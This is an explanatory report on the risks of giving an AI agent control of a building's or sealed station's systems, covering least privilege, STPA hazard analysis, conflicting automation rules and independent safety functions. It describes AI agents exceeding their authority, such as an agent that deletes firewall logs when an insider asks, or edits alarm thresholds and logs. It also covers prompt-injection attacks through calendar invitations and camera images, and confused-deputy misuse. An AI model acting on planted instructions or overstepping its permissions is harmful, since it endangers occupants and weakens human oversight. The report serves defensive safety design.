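# Giving an AI agent control of a facility's systems: integration hazards, least privilege and monitoring coverage

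## What facility control systems do and what complete access to them would mean

A facility control system consists of the sensors, controllers, actuators and software that run the physical functions of a building or plant, such as air, heating, power, fire protection, doors and cameras. It is a form of operational technology (OT), or computing that monitors or changes physical processes, as opposed to office IT such as email and accounts. People and fixed programs have long run these systems together. Vendors now offer to add an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose actions and carry them out through tools.

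An owner who connects an agent has to decide which control points it may use. A control point is a single value that someone can read or command, such as a temperature, a fan speed or the state of a door lock. A cautious owner lets the agent read a few of them. Complete access, the other extreme, is permission to read and command every control point in every subsystem, including settings and logs.

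### From sensor to supervisory screen

The basic unit of control is the loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (September 2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the operators want, and calculates a correction. It sends the correction to an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, which changes the process.

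In NIST's ventilation example, sensors send a room's temperature and humidity to a building controller. If the readings drift from the set points, the controller signals a variable air volume box, a unit in the duct that adjusts airflow. The room warms or cools, the sensors register the change, and the loop repeats automatically. Operators watch the process on a supervisory screen, called a human-machine interface, where they can also change the set points and adjust the controller. Loops can be nested, so that the result of one becomes the set point of the next, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. A language model that takes several seconds to reply is too slow for the fastest loops, and an agent would normally work at the supervisory level, changing set points and switching equipment on or off.

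Engineers commonly sort the equipment by its distance from the physical process, using a scheme from the 1990s called the Purdue model.

| Level | What sits there | Example from ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, fan motor |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that holds a room at its set point |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's ventilation screen |
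| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The database of past temperatures and fan speeds |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The energy report, the maintenance budget |

The levels matter because network designers put barriers between them. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a Level 4 machine cannot connect directly to anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. Behind those barriers there is often little further checking. NIST notes that many Level 0 sensors and actuators have no means of authentication, so someone could replay or fake their data.

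CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, describe where AI is usually used on this ladder in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), which they wrote with seven other agencies. Predictive machine-learning models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, on jobs such as spotting equipment that is about to fail. Language models typically work at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network. Giving a language-model agent complete access would undo this arrangement. Even if every message passed through the proper intermediate servers, software on the business side would be setting values on the plant floor, and the barriers between the levels would protect the plant much less than their designers intended.

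### Four kinds of access

Consider an invented research station, sealed off from the outside air. It has 20 occupants, 2,000 cubic metres of air, 60 cameras, and subsystems for carbon dioxide removal, fire protection, doors and power. Its control system has 1,200 control points. Operators can command 400 of them and can only read the other 800. (All of these figures are invented.)

One fan at this station pushes cabin air through the carbon dioxide removal unit. An agent might have permission to do four quite different things with that fan.

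- **Reading:** the agent sees the fan's speed and the carbon dioxide level.
- **Commanding a value:** the agent sets the fan to a lower speed or moves the set point.
- **Changing control logic:** the agent rewrites the program in the controller, for instance the rule that speeds the fan up when carbon dioxide rises.
- **Changing alarms or logs:** the agent raises the level at which the alarm sounds, silences the alarm, or edits the record of what happened.

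Reading is the least dangerous of the four, but it is riskier than people tend to assume. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that ordinary measurements such as temperatures and flow rates can reveal what an organisation is doing. The station's cameras reveal much more. Reading also brings outside text and images into the agent's input, and the agent may treat some of this content as instructions (prompt injection).

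Commanding a value has an immediate effect, so somebody will usually notice it. A change to control logic may do nothing for months, until the condition it governs arises. NIST recommends a procedure for managing changes to control logic, because badly tested or malicious changes can disrupt the system. Changes to alarms and logs have no direct physical effect, but they affect whether people find out about the other changes.

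Suppose the agent mistakenly slows the fan to save power. If it can only command values, the carbon dioxide level rises, the alarm sounds, and an operator checks the log and turns the fan back up. With complete access, the same mistake can do more harm. The agent may have raised the alarm threshold last month because the crew complained about nuisance alarms. It may also have simplified the rule that would have sped the fan up again, and deleted old log entries to free storage. This can happen without an attacker, and each change could look sensible to someone reviewing it on its own.

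NIST's list of possible OT incidents includes the same elements as separate entries: unauthorized changes to commands or alarm thresholds, false information sent to operators, altered software and settings, and interference with safety systems. NIST was considering intruders, insiders and human error, not AI agents, but complete access gives one account the means to cause all of these incidents. The count of 400 commandable points is also a poor measure of what the invented station's owner is handing over, because an agent that can rewrite a controller can change the behavior of many points at once and change what the 800 readings mean.

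In their May 2026 guidance on agentic AI, ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies describe a hypothetical case. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad permission to write files so that it can do this. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent's permissions let it delete logs that the insider had no right to delete.

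### Least privilege

The usual rule for how much access a program should have is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, held that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. For an agent, the principle should also cover time, so that a permission expires when the task ends.

At the invented station, an agent that writes the weekly energy report needs to read the power meters and some fan speeds, but it needs none of the 400 commands. An agent that reduces ventilation in empty storerooms at night needs to command a few fans, within limits, during those hours. It doesn't need access to the doors or the alarm thresholds.

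Two other principles in the 1975 paper help make this work in practice. The first is fail-safe defaults, which the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise as basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". The agent can do nothing until somebody permits it, so it has no access to a control point that everybody forgot about. If the owner lists forbidden points instead, the agent will have access to any valve a contractor adds later, from the day it is installed.

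The second is complete mediation, which means the system checks authority at every access to every object. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe how an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" when a system checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result. In a building, a permission can also become outdated without an attacker, because conditions change. A command to close a damper may be fine at noon but wrong ten minutes later, when there is smoke in the corridor.

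Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity that receives permissions, and treat it as the unit of accountability. An agent that works through a technician's login is not a separate principal, so the log will attribute its actions to the technician. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want AI systems to be logged under an identity distinct from that of any ordinary machine or user.

Least privilege requires somebody to know in advance what the task needs, a difficulty its advocates sometimes pass over. This is easy for the energy report, but much harder when the owner gives the agent an open goal, such as "keep the station comfortable and use less power", because the attraction of an agent is that nobody has to list the steps. In another hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to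 reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only at the start.

### Safety and security are different problems

Least privilege is a security principle, and CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish security from safety. They define security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. By safety they mean functional safety, which concerns physical harm to people or property from the processes that OT controls.

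The difference between safety and security is easy to miss with AI agents because much of the advice about them comes from security specialists. An agent at the invented station that has exactly the right permissions can still order too little ventilation, leaving the occupants short of fresh air even though nobody has broken in and every check has passed. Permissions can limit the effects of such an error, but they cannot ensure that a permitted command is a good one. Plants therefore have safety functions, which bring the process to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises, whatever caused it.

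Security and safety sometimes conflict. A door that stays locked when the power fails is good for security but may be very dangerous in a fire. NIST acknowledges such conflicts and says that a security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

### The case for broad access

Owners and vendors say they want an agent with broad access because they are short of skilled staff and because building problems spread across subsystems.

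Noda, a Washington company that sells AI for commercial buildings, features the staffing argument prominently in its marketing. According to *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* (Russo, 2026), the company launched its agentic product in July 2026 to ease a shortage of building operators. It claims that the platform finds, fixes and verifies problems "without requiring human intervention". Its self-reported figures include a portfolio of 1,200 buildings, an 80 percent cut in manual workflows and a 40 percent cut in the time from identifying a problem to resolving it.

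Some of Noda's figures are hard to interpret. Its chief executive, Kate Henningsen, told Russo that the technology was only about 32 percent accurate a year earlier, but the article gives neither the current figure nor what the percentage measured. She also used the same figure, 15 percent, first for the share of AI-generated work recommendations that staff carry out and then for the share of vacant jobs that owners can fill. The staff shortage may well be real. Juan Picon, who runs the building automation business of Honeywell Technologies, a large maker of building controls, likewise speaks of owners with "fewer skilled resources" in Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026), though he also has something to sell. A shortage is a reason to use an agent, but it also leaves too few people to check on it.

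The second argument seems stronger. Mike Gillespie, of the security consultancy Advent-IM, observes that energy systems optimise energy and security systems optimise security, while building managers have to trade one against the other. Reducing ventilation, for example, saves money but may harm the occupants. He imagines an agent that notices a half-empty wing and adjusts its lighting, heating and cleaning, but also restricts access permissions and changes the security patrols. Gillespie can see why this looks efficient, but he asks who authorised it. He also expects organisations to end up with several specialised agents that negotiate with one another, rather than one agent in charge of everything.

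But the argument supports broad read access much more strongly than broad authority to issue commands. An agent needs data from the doors and perhaps the cameras to detect that a wing is empty, though this doesn't mean it needs to be able to lock anything.

The most prominent current product is Forge Cognition, which Honeywell Technologies (2026) announced in October 2026 as a platform whose agents "autonomously coordinate actions across supported existing systems". Customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and the company says operators set the level of oversight and can override the platform at any time. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) lists the pilot sites: NVIDIA's Voyager campus, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt University, and Honeywell's own campuses in Bangalore and Richardson, Texas. The article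 also gives a figure of more than 300,000 sites, but this is Honeywell's whole installed base, to which the product might spread, rather than the number of sites using it now. Neither account includes results from the pilots.

The three modes concern how much the agent does without a person. Which control points the agent may command in each mode is a separate decision, which Honeywell's announcement leaves open. The applications it describes in most detail are fairly modest: sorting alarms, predicting equipment faults and simulating energy use. But even without controlling any equipment, an agent that classifies alarms and reduces false positives influences what operators notice, which belongs with the fourth kind of access.

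Facility control systems are set to become more connected. Honeywell expects to unveil Niagara 5, the next version of a widely used building software framework, in early 2027, and says it will connect heating and ventilation, fire, security, access control, lighting and energy systems from any vendor. For heavy industry, the company introduced the control platform Experion Cognition in June 2026, to provide recommendations and automated decisions at Borouge International's Ruwais complex in the United Arab Emirates (Honeywell, 2026). Honeywell calls the work there a proof of concept.

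### The case against

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner government agencies advise otherwise, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments because they may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They prefer that the control network push data out to an AI system that needs it, rather than give the system the standing inward connection that an agent with complete access would need.

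The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners goes further, advising organisations never to give agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The guidance is mainly about agents in IT environments and refers readers to the earlier document for OT, so applying it to a ventilation plant requires an inference. That inference seems safe, because an agent too unreliable for unrestricted access to a payments system is unlikely to be reliable enough for unrestricted access to a sealed station's air supply.

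Neither document bans agents. The later one allows for access that grows in phases, and the earlier one includes a worked example of AI for predictive maintenance with read-only access to plant data. Both use hypothetical scenarios, and their advice rests on expert judgement rather than measured failure rates for agents in buildings, where the technology has a short record. Vendors have deployments, but what they have published so far is mostly their own claims. On this evidence, the agencies' position is easier to defend for complete access than for narrower arrangements, where much depends on what counts as low-risk.

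That phrase is hard to apply because the risk of a command depends on the place and on what else is happening there, so an owner cannot judge it from the name of the control point. Most people would consider slowing a ventilation fan overnight a low-risk task in an office with windows that open, but at the invented station the same command affects whether 20 people can breathe.

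## Finding the hazards that appear when one agent controls several subsystems

An agent that can give commands in two subsystems may combine those commands in ways that neither subsystem's designer considered. For example, a ventilation engineer can check that closing a damper, the plate that opens or closes an air duct, leaves enough fresh air in the room. But the engineer probably didn't write the fire plan, which may need that damper open to let smoke out.

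### Why safe subsystems can be unsafe together

Safety engineer Nancy Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes how rental cars once halted the ferries of coastal Washington state. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as cars on a ferry do. No part of any car had failed, but when the ferries arrived, nobody could drive the rental cars off, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks.

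Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by dividing a system into components, estimating how likely each one is to fail, and combining the results. Leveson argues that this works only if the components operate independently, behave the same way together as they do alone, and interact only in ways that an analyst can examine two components at a time. She thinks these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment but are often false for systems that depend on software.

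When a component does fail, its connections to other components may make the failure worse. Leveson cites two aircraft batteries that malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, although the manufacturer had expected one such malfunction in every 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had a system that opened valves to carry smoke away from the cabin. The battery fault also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move.

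The invented station could have an accident of this kind with three rules that look sensible on their own. (The rules are invented too.)

- To save energy, the agent closes the dampers at night in any wing where the motion sensors have detected nobody for half an hour.
- When there is smoke in a corridor, the fire panel opens the corridor's exhaust damper, so that a fan can draw the smoke into a filter.
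- When somebody opens a laboratory door without a badge, the security system locks the corridor doors until a crew member clears the alarm.

One night a fire starts in the storeroom wing, where a technician is sitting still at a bench. The fire panel opens the exhaust damper. A few minutes later the agent detects no movement in the wing and closes the damper. The technician smells smoke and hurries out without her badge, and the corridor doors lock in front of her. She is trapped in a smoky corridor even though every rule worked as its author intended.

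Three ordinary controllers could cause the same accident without any AI, but an engineer can compare their fixed rules to look for conflicts. An agent with an open goal, such as saving energy, decides for itself which dampers to close on a given night. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that security analysts have no fixed program to examine, because an agent in effect writes many programs as it runs. Anyone looking for safety conflicts has the same problem.

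Least privilege doesn't solve the problem either. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) showed that home automation apps can interfere with one another even if each has only the permissions it needs. At the station, the energy task needs to close dampers, so least privilege would not remove that permission.

### Finding dangerous commands with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding these combinations in advance. It treats safety as a control problem, so the analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even when every part is working. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the work into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. The definitions used here come from Thomas's tutorial chapter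 in Leveson's handbook.

The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. At the station these might include death or injury (L1) and a leak of private camera footage (L2). A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The station's hazards might be:

- H1: people are breathing smoke (L1).
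- H2: people are breathing air with too much carbon dioxide (L1).
- H3: people cannot leave an area that contains fire or smoke (L1).
- H4: outsiders can see the camera images (L2).

"The damper motor fails" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Thomas advises analysts to group their hazards if they have more than about seven to ten. He also tells them not to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list is meant to specify what unsafe means.

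The control structure is a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the information they receive in return. At the station, the crew give the agent its goals, and the agent sends commands to the ventilation, door and power controllers. The fire panel also sends commands to the ventilation controller. The diagram makes it obvious that both the agent and the fire panel can move the exhaust damper, and that nobody has decided whose command should take priority.

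The analyst also works out what information the controller needs for each of its responsibilities and which measurements would provide it. An agent that closes dampers in empty rooms needs data on occupancy and smoke. If the owner has given it access only to the power meters and fan speeds, it has neither. The analyst may therefore recommend more read access than the energy task seemed to need.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for circumstances in which a hazard would arise because the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. A partial table for the command "close damper" at the invented station might look like this.

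| What goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Smoke enters the supply duct, and the agent leaves the damper to the sleeping quarters open | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The agent closes the corridor's exhaust damper while there is smoke in the corridor | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent closes the laboratory damper at the scheduled hour, before the last two people have left | H2 |
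| Wrong duration | The agent closes the damper to the sleeping quarters because of smoke, and keeps it closed for hours after the smoke has cleared | H2 |

In the first two rows, the agent may have to close one damper and leave another open during the same fire, so a simple ban would not work. Thomas therefore insists that every entry include its context. He points out that engineers would not have put a command in the design if it were always unsafe.

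Analysts also keep an entry in the table when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may not work when it is needed. Each entry then becomes a requirement, such as "the agent must not close the exhaust damper while there is smoke in the corridor", which engineers can enforce with an interlock or a limit on the agent's commands.

The last step is to explain how each dangerous command could come about. The motion sensors may have missed the technician because she was sitting still. The smoke reading may be ten minutes old. An outsider may have planted an instruction in a document the agent read. The analyst also considers correct commands that have no effect, such as an order to open a damper that has lost power.

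According to the STPA handbook, a control structure typically leaves out purely physical relationships, such as which components are close together or how a fire spreads. This is a weakness in buildings, where many conflicts arise through shared air, circuits and corridors, so an analyst also needs a map of the ducts, wiring and exits.

The evidence for STPA comes largely from the people who promote it. Leveson reports that in many comparisons STPA cost much less than the older methods and found every accident scenario they found, plus others, many involving software. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), however, calls the method labour-intensive and names cost as the main limit on its use. Asking four questions about each of the invented station's 400 commandable points would make 1,600 questions, although one good analysis of "close damper" would cover many dampers.

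An owner could use a language model to look for these hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes such a tool and then applies STPA to the tool itself, using a control structure that includes the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer on call. Analysing the tool as well seems right, because a model that misses a hazard in the analysis may well miss it again when it is running the building.

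### What searches for conflicting rules have found

Researchers have studied these conflicts mostly in smart homes, where many automation rules are short and public. Chi and colleagues took 90 apps from the public collection for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform, compared them in pairs, and found that many could interfere with each other. For example, one app switched on the air conditioning when a room was too hot, and another switched devices off when electricity use passed a threshold. If the air conditioner pushed the home over the threshold, the second app switched it off as soon as the first switched it on.

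They also built two apps that could give opposite commands to the same window opener and ran them together. In some runs the opener only switched on, in some it only switched off, and in others it did both, in either order. A conflict like this could go unnoticed in testing and cause trouble later, especially as it arises only when the conditions for both apps' rules hold.

*TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) worked on a larger scale, using software to check 204 groups of rules, averaging 31 rules each, sampled from 1,108 apps. It found 533 violations of safety and other requirements. In one case, a rule ran a fan for 15 minutes whenever carbon dioxide exceeded 1,000 parts per million, and another ran the same fan for 15 minutes at noon. If carbon dioxide passed the limit at 12:10, the noon rule would switch the fan off after five minutes instead of 15. Both rules turn the fan on, so someone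 looking only for opposite commands would probably miss the conflict.

The figure of 533 is not an estimate of how common such conflicts are in real homes, because Yu and Liu deliberately grouped apps that control related devices, chose many of the settings and delays at random, and simulated some wrongly connected devices. Their work does show that conflicts are easy to create from ordinary apps.

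Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, come closest to the situation of a facility owner. They simulated a building of 70 apartments with 203 rules, which they adapted from public examples. Of these rules, 88 were involved in a conflict, and 39 apartments had at least one. The researchers distinguish three types of conflict:

- In 38 cases, two rules gave contradictory commands to the same device.
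- In 31 cases, one rule changed a physical condition, such as temperature or smoke, that affected another rule.
- In 19 cases, the conflict arose through the way devices were connected or placed. For example, an energy-saving rule switches off a smart plug at night, and the plug happens to power a security camera.

The camera example matters for the station because nobody has told the agent to touch the camera, and its permissions might even forbid it. Light can have the same effect as wiring. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes an app that turns on a lamp when a door opens, which stops a security app that records only in the dark.

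None of these studies measured conflicts in an occupied building, and the rules were mostly simple "if this happens, do that" rules. A professionally designed control system should have fewer contradictions than a collection of apps by unrelated developers, but a facility has many more connections, and a sealed one has far less margin for error. An owner could reasonably expect conflicts and search for them, but these studies don't establish how often they would occur in a facility.

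### How outside text can reach the equipment

Conflicts of this kind can arise without an attacker, but connecting subsystems also gives attackers new routes. Tampering with a calendar by itself can at worst send people to the wrong meeting. If an agent reads the calendar and also controls the ventilation, anyone who can add an entry may be able to influence the ventilation through prompt injection. Work orders, emails and camera images provide similar routes.

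Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated this with Google's Gemini assistant. They sent their own accounts calendar invitations with instructions hidden in the titles. Gemini read the titles when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, switched on a boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and, in some cases, calendar settings that let the invitation through.

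Google had taken precautions against this kind of attack. Gemini used separate agents for services such as the calendar and home devices, with a central model to coordinate them. Only the central model could start another agent, and each agent's working context was private. But the calendar agent had to pass its results to the central model, and those results included the planted instruction. The central model then called the home agent, which had permission to operate the window.

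Gillespie expects building owners to use several specialised agents. This separation doesn't prevent calendar text from affecting the dampers if a shared coordinator reads text from one agent and gives orders to another. The owner has to trace the path from each source of outside text to each actuator, including paths that pass through several agents.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks, including some that deleted appointments or streamed video of the user. They rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as high to critical, on a scale adapted from car security. For safety, they rated opening a window as severe, because a burglar might climb in, and switching on a boiler as moderate. These ratings are for a home, and the unexpected use of a heater or an outside hatch could be much worse at the sealed station.

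Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In June, Google said it had introduced more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and software that detects prompt injection, and had tested these measures extensively. It called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video. The researchers estimated that the defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

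The demonstrations show that the attack route existed, but not how often an attack would succeed. Google has long since replaced the models involved, so the demonstrations are weak evidence about the assistants on sale now. User confirmation is a sensible defence for opening an apartment window, where the user is already talking to the assistant, but it helps less when an agent adjusts the ventilation overnight with no user there to confirm.

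All the attacks on home devices used text, but Nassi and colleagues define this class of attack to include images and sound. If the station's agent interprets pictures from the 60 cameras, a printed notice in front of one becomes part of its input. Someone could therefore try to give the agent instructions anywhere a camera can see, including areas open to visitors. An analyst should include those places on the map of routes even without knowing how reliably such an attempt would work.

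Telling the agent never to follow instructions that it finds in documents or images would also block legitimate ones. An agent that ignored a work order saying "close the damper in room 12 before the filter change" would be useless for maintenance. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the difference between a harmful injection and a useful new instruction depends on where the text came from and how much it changes the task. They add that current agents have difficulty establishing the source of an instruction.

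The owner also cannot rely on the model to make this judgement correctly every time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99 percent of the time, and point out that attackers can exploit the other 1 percent. An attacker who can send calendar invitations can send many of them, which makes it more likely that one will succeed.

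### The confused deputy

Suppose a visitor to the station wants to enter a laboratory. Her badge doesn't open the door, so she asks the agent to open it. The agent has permission to operate the door, and the door controller checks only the agent's permission, so the door opens.

This is an example of the confused deputy pattern, which ASD's ACSC and its partners describe as a user with few privileges getting a more privileged agent to do something the user could not do directly. Unlike prompt injection, it doesn't require hidden text, and the agent may have understood the request perfectly. The visitor may also be honest. She may have left her coat in the laboratory and assume that the agent would refuse if there were a problem.

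The problem is hard to avoid when one agent serves many people. The agent needs enough permissions to do what any of them may legitimately request, so it usually has more authority than the person talking to it. When it acts for that person, it has to identify them and apply their permissions as well as its own.

In the procurement example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs appear legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions, which delays detection. At the station, the door log would record that the agent opened the laboratory but might not include the visitor.

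A request that doesn't mention the door can also unlock it by setting off a combination of subsystems. Marghalani and colleagues describe an apartment in which a robot vacuum cleaner passes the motion sensor in the entrance hall. One rule treats the movement as a sign that somebody is home, and another unlocks the front door when somebody is home during the day. A visitor who is allowed to request cleaning could therefore get the door unlocked by asking an agent to start the vacuum cleaner. An agent that checked her permissions for each device would find nothing wrong, so catching the problem requires someone to know what the cleaning will set off.

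### When a single controller is better

A reasonable argument for broad access is that if the conflicts arise because the ventilation, fire and door systems don't coordinate, the solution may be to put one agent in charge of them all. That agent could determine that the damper must stay open and the doors must unlock, which none of the separate controllers can do.

Leveson gives the example of air traffic. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control manages the traffic as a whole, which keeps the aircraft apart and uses the airspace well, even though some flights get a worse route.

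But a single controller can resolve only the conflicts it identifies. Marghalani and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 the rules of their simulated building with and without a map of how the devices affected one another. The model identified 42 of the 88 conflicting rules from the text of the rules alone and 70 with the map, though its false alarms rose from 14 to 20. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the number identified to 62 without the map and 79 with it, so part of the original difference was due to the prompt.

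Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models would probably do better, but no model can deduce from a lighting schedule that a camera is plugged into the same socket as the lights. Even when given the map, but no examples, the model missed 15 of the 31 conflicts that arose through shared physical conditions. These conflicts are the most worrying for the station because its occupants all depend on the same air.

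The agent also needs to know which goal takes priority when goals conflict. An agent told to save energy, keep intruders out and protect the crew still has to decide whether to unlock a door in a smoky corridor. The owner should make that decision in advance and build it into an interlock, so it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement during a fire.

Central control has drawbacks even when the agent has good information and clear priorities. The handbook notes that a single chain of command can improve coordination but may respond more slowly and depends more heavily on the central controller. If the station's agent wrongly concludes that the storeroom wing is empty, that one mistake may lead it to close the dampers, lock the doors and turn off the lights. Separate controllers with their own sensors would be less likely to fail at the same time.

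An agent can provide much of the benefit without controlling the equipment. The system that Marghalani and colleagues built looks for conflicts before the rules go into use, explains them and proposes repairs, but it cannot apply a repair until a person approves it. At the station, an agent with read access to the rules and the duct map could warn the crew ahead of time that the energy rule will close the exhaust damper during a fire.

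## Keeping life support and fire safety independent of the agent

An agent that can only warn the crew about a damper cannot close it by mistake. Most owners will want the agent to do more than warn, so they have to decide which functions it must be unable to change. They can start with the time to harm, or the time between a bad command and somebody getting hurt. A mistake may be only a nuisance if the crew have hours to notice and undo it, but if they have minutes, they need protection that works independently of both the crew and the agent.

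### How long the air would last

Ventilation engineers often assume that an adult gives off about 0.3 litres of carbon dioxide a minute, or 18 litres an hour. If the removal unit at the invented station stopped, its 20 occupants would add 360 litres an hour to 2,000 cubic metres of air. In parts per million (ppm), the increase is:

rise per hour = 1,000 × litres emitted per hour ÷ cubic metres of air

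For the whole station this gives 180 ppm an hour. For one person in a closed cabin of 12 cubic metres it gives 1,500 ppm an hour. (The station and the cabin are invented, and both start at 1,000 ppm.)

| What happens | Rise per hour | Time to 5,000 ppm | Time to 40,000 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal stops for the whole station | 180 ppm | about 22 hours | about 9 days |
| One person is in a closed cabin | 1,500 ppm | about 2 hours 40 minutes | 26 hours |

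The two thresholds come from *Carbon dioxide*, a reference page by NIOSH, the US institute for workplace health. It gives 5,000 ppm as the limit for average exposure over a working day, 30,000 ppm as the limit for short exposures, and 40,000 ppm as immediately dangerous to life or health. An older NIOSH document, also titled *Carbon dioxide* (1994), cites reports of intoxication after 30 minutes at 50,000 ppm and unconsciousness within a few minutes at 70,000 ppm. So 5,000 ppm is a cautious limit, and nobody would collapse on reaching it. But it is meant for workers who go home after a shift, and the station's crew breathe the same air day and night.

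These times are approximate. According to NIST, the usual estimates of how much carbon dioxide people produce may be off by as much as 25 percent. If the crew produced 25 percent more than assumed, the 22 hours would shrink to about 18, and the time in the cabin to just over two hours. People also produce less when asleep and more when exercising. The calculation assumes that the air mixes evenly, which it may not do once the fans have stopped.

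The cabin is the more worrying case because a corridor sensor would show nothing unusual while the cabin's air got worse. A fire is even more urgent, since smoke can trap people within minutes.

People may fail to act even when they have enough time. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may improve to one in 100. A crew with 22 hours would presumably do better than one in ten, but a person asleep in the cabin might do much worse.

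The crew also can't use the 22 hours if they don't know that the removal unit has stopped. The agent therefore must not control the carbon dioxide alarm, even though the gas builds up slowly. The same applies to the fire panel, the release of exit doors, and the minimum airflow to each occupied room.

The power supply to all of these also belongs on the list. HSE counts everything a safety function needs, including its utilities, as part of the safety system. It distinguishes passive protection, such as removing power, from active protection, which has to keep operating. Cutting power makes an electric heater safe, but cutting power to the carbon dioxide removal fan starts the 22-hour period. An agent that manages the station's electricity could cut power to the fan without any permission over the ventilation.

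### Separating safety functions from ordinary control

Refineries and chemical plants have long kept their safety functions in a system separate from the ordinary control system. The International Electrotechnical Commission sets out the principles in two standards, IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which applies them to the process industries.

The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) required the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the owner builds the control system to the safety standard too. The two systems may exchange operating information. According to a note, neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to their software should be able to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function.

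An owner can check the separation by assuming that the agent has used programming access to rewrite every ordinary controller at the station in the worst possible way. The separation is adequate if the fire panel would still work, the exit doors would still open and the carbon dioxide alarm would still sound.

IEC also limits how much reliability an owner may claim for an ordinary control system:

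- The owner may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, which is about 11 years.
- If the owner relies on it to stop a hazard, the reduction in risk must be below a factor of ten. In other words, the owner has to assume that it will fail more than one time in ten when it matters.

Suppose the station's ordinary control system, including the agent, wrongly stops the removal fan once in 11 years. A separate safety function of the lowest grade that IEC recognises reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, so the crew would have neither ventilation nor protection once in roughly 110 to 1,100 years. If the owner relies on the agent to notice the stopped fan, the factor is below 10. It may be close to 1 if the agent itself stopped the fan, and IEC warns that the control system may cause the event.

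These figures are limits on what an owner may claim, not measurements. IEC wrote them for conventional control systems, which engineers understand far better than language models, so giving an agent the same credit would be generous.

A later edition, IEC (2016), has replaced the 2003 text, but Kenexis, a safety consultancy, still describes a limit of ten in its podcast on the standard. Kenexis also stresses that a hot standby, a second controller waiting to take over from the first, is not redundancy. The same caution should apply to running a second copy of an agent to check the first, because a work order that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other.

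A shared sensor can also undermine the separation. If the cabin's only carbon dioxide sensor sticks at 800 ppm, the agent could conclude that the air is good and ask for less ventilation, while the alarm, which uses the same sensor, stays silent. IEC restricts such sharing because one fault both creates the danger and disables the protection. The alarm should have its own sensor, preferably of a different type, so the same defect is less likely to affect both.

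IEC treats an alarm as part of the safety system if the plant's safety depends on somebody responding to it. HSE relays industry guidance that safety alarms should be independent of the control system, have the highest priority and stay visible while active. This limits the alarm sorting that vendors propose for agents. An agent may group nuisance alarms from the storeroom lights, but it should not be able to hide the carbon dioxide alarm.

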